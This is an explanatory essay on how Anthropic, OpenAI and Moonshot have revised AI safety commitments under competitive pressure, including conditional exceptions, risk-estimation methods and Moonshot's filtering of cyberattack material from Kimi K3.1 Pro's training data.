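Anthropic no longer promises to pause if its safeguards fall short. It now sets public goals for them in a "roadmap" and reports on whether it has met them. Many of the stricter requirements became recommendations for the whole industry. For example, if a model could significantly help experts create new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong argument that neither customers nor thieves could use it to make a catastrophe much more likely. This would probably require security that could stop most attacks by the best state hackers.

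Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that promises by one company no longer made sense when competitors were moving ahead. Anthropic also found that the thresholds in its policy were harder to judge than it had expected and that governments had been slow to act on AI safety.

A promise that Anthropic did not expect to keep would have misled the public. With the weaker promise, outsiders get a risk report every three to six months and some external reviews. But Anthropic also gave up the incentive the threat of a pause had provided, and a company that sets its own goals can choose ones it would have met anyway.

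Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. The July 8 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), keeps the roadmap, the risk reports and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. When the third version came out, Time reported that Anthropic had promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

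OpenAI had added its own exception in April 2025, when it revised its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own requirements. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules, so this exception may change or be removed.

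These conditions prevent OpenAI from copying the least careful developer, but a careless release can still lower standards elsewhere. Suppose that one poorly protected model creates a 4% chance a year of a major attack, and each additional one adds only half a percentage point because most attackers would already be using the first. Four other developers could each truthfully say that relaxing their safeguards would add little risk. If all four relaxed them, the chance would rise to 6%.

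Anthropic tries to deal with this by estimating, for each danger, both the risk its models add to what other developers have already created and the risk if every developer behaved as Anthropic does. In the example, the first estimate would be half a point for each developer that relaxed its safeguards, which leaves out most of the problem. The second would include it, but only a developer that acted on that estimate would keep its safeguards.

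Promises to match competitors can strengthen or weaken safeguards. If several developers promised to match the most careful one, a single improvement could spread to all of them. But an exception that lets developers do less if the least careful one does gives that company influence over everyone else's safeguards.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Dangerous abilities may spread more easily than safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that its progress may help other developers build equally powerful systems without equivalent safeguards. One way this can happen is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. The copy can gain much of the original's ability without its filters and monitoring.

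A recent Chinese model is a partial exception. Moonshot, a developer in Beijing, released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, after removing material about cyberattacks from its training. According to The Next Web, this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. Accepting a less capable product goes further than publishing a document, but the released model is still far better at hacking than the previous one.

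Moonshot said it aimed to limit misuse. It also had a technical reason to work on the training material. It planned to let anyone download the model, which it did on November 4, and most safeguards for a downloadable model have to be built in before release. Moonshot may have been imitating American developers. When OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025, it said it had filtered out some training data about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

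Political pressure could have contributed too. In September, US security agencies had accused Moonshot and five other Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, which gave Moonshot a reason to look responsible abroad. Buyers' demands are a less likely explanation, since companies that test their own defences would prefer the more capable version. Moonshot has not disclosed enough to tell these motives apart.

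By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro led open-weight models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Other developers can therefore see that Moonshot removed the material and still ranked first in that group. If they do the same before any government requires it, that would be stronger evidence of imitation than the safety frameworks are. They may also notice that anyone who downloads the model can train it on the missing material, and that a competitor who leaves the material in can offer a better hacking tool from the start.
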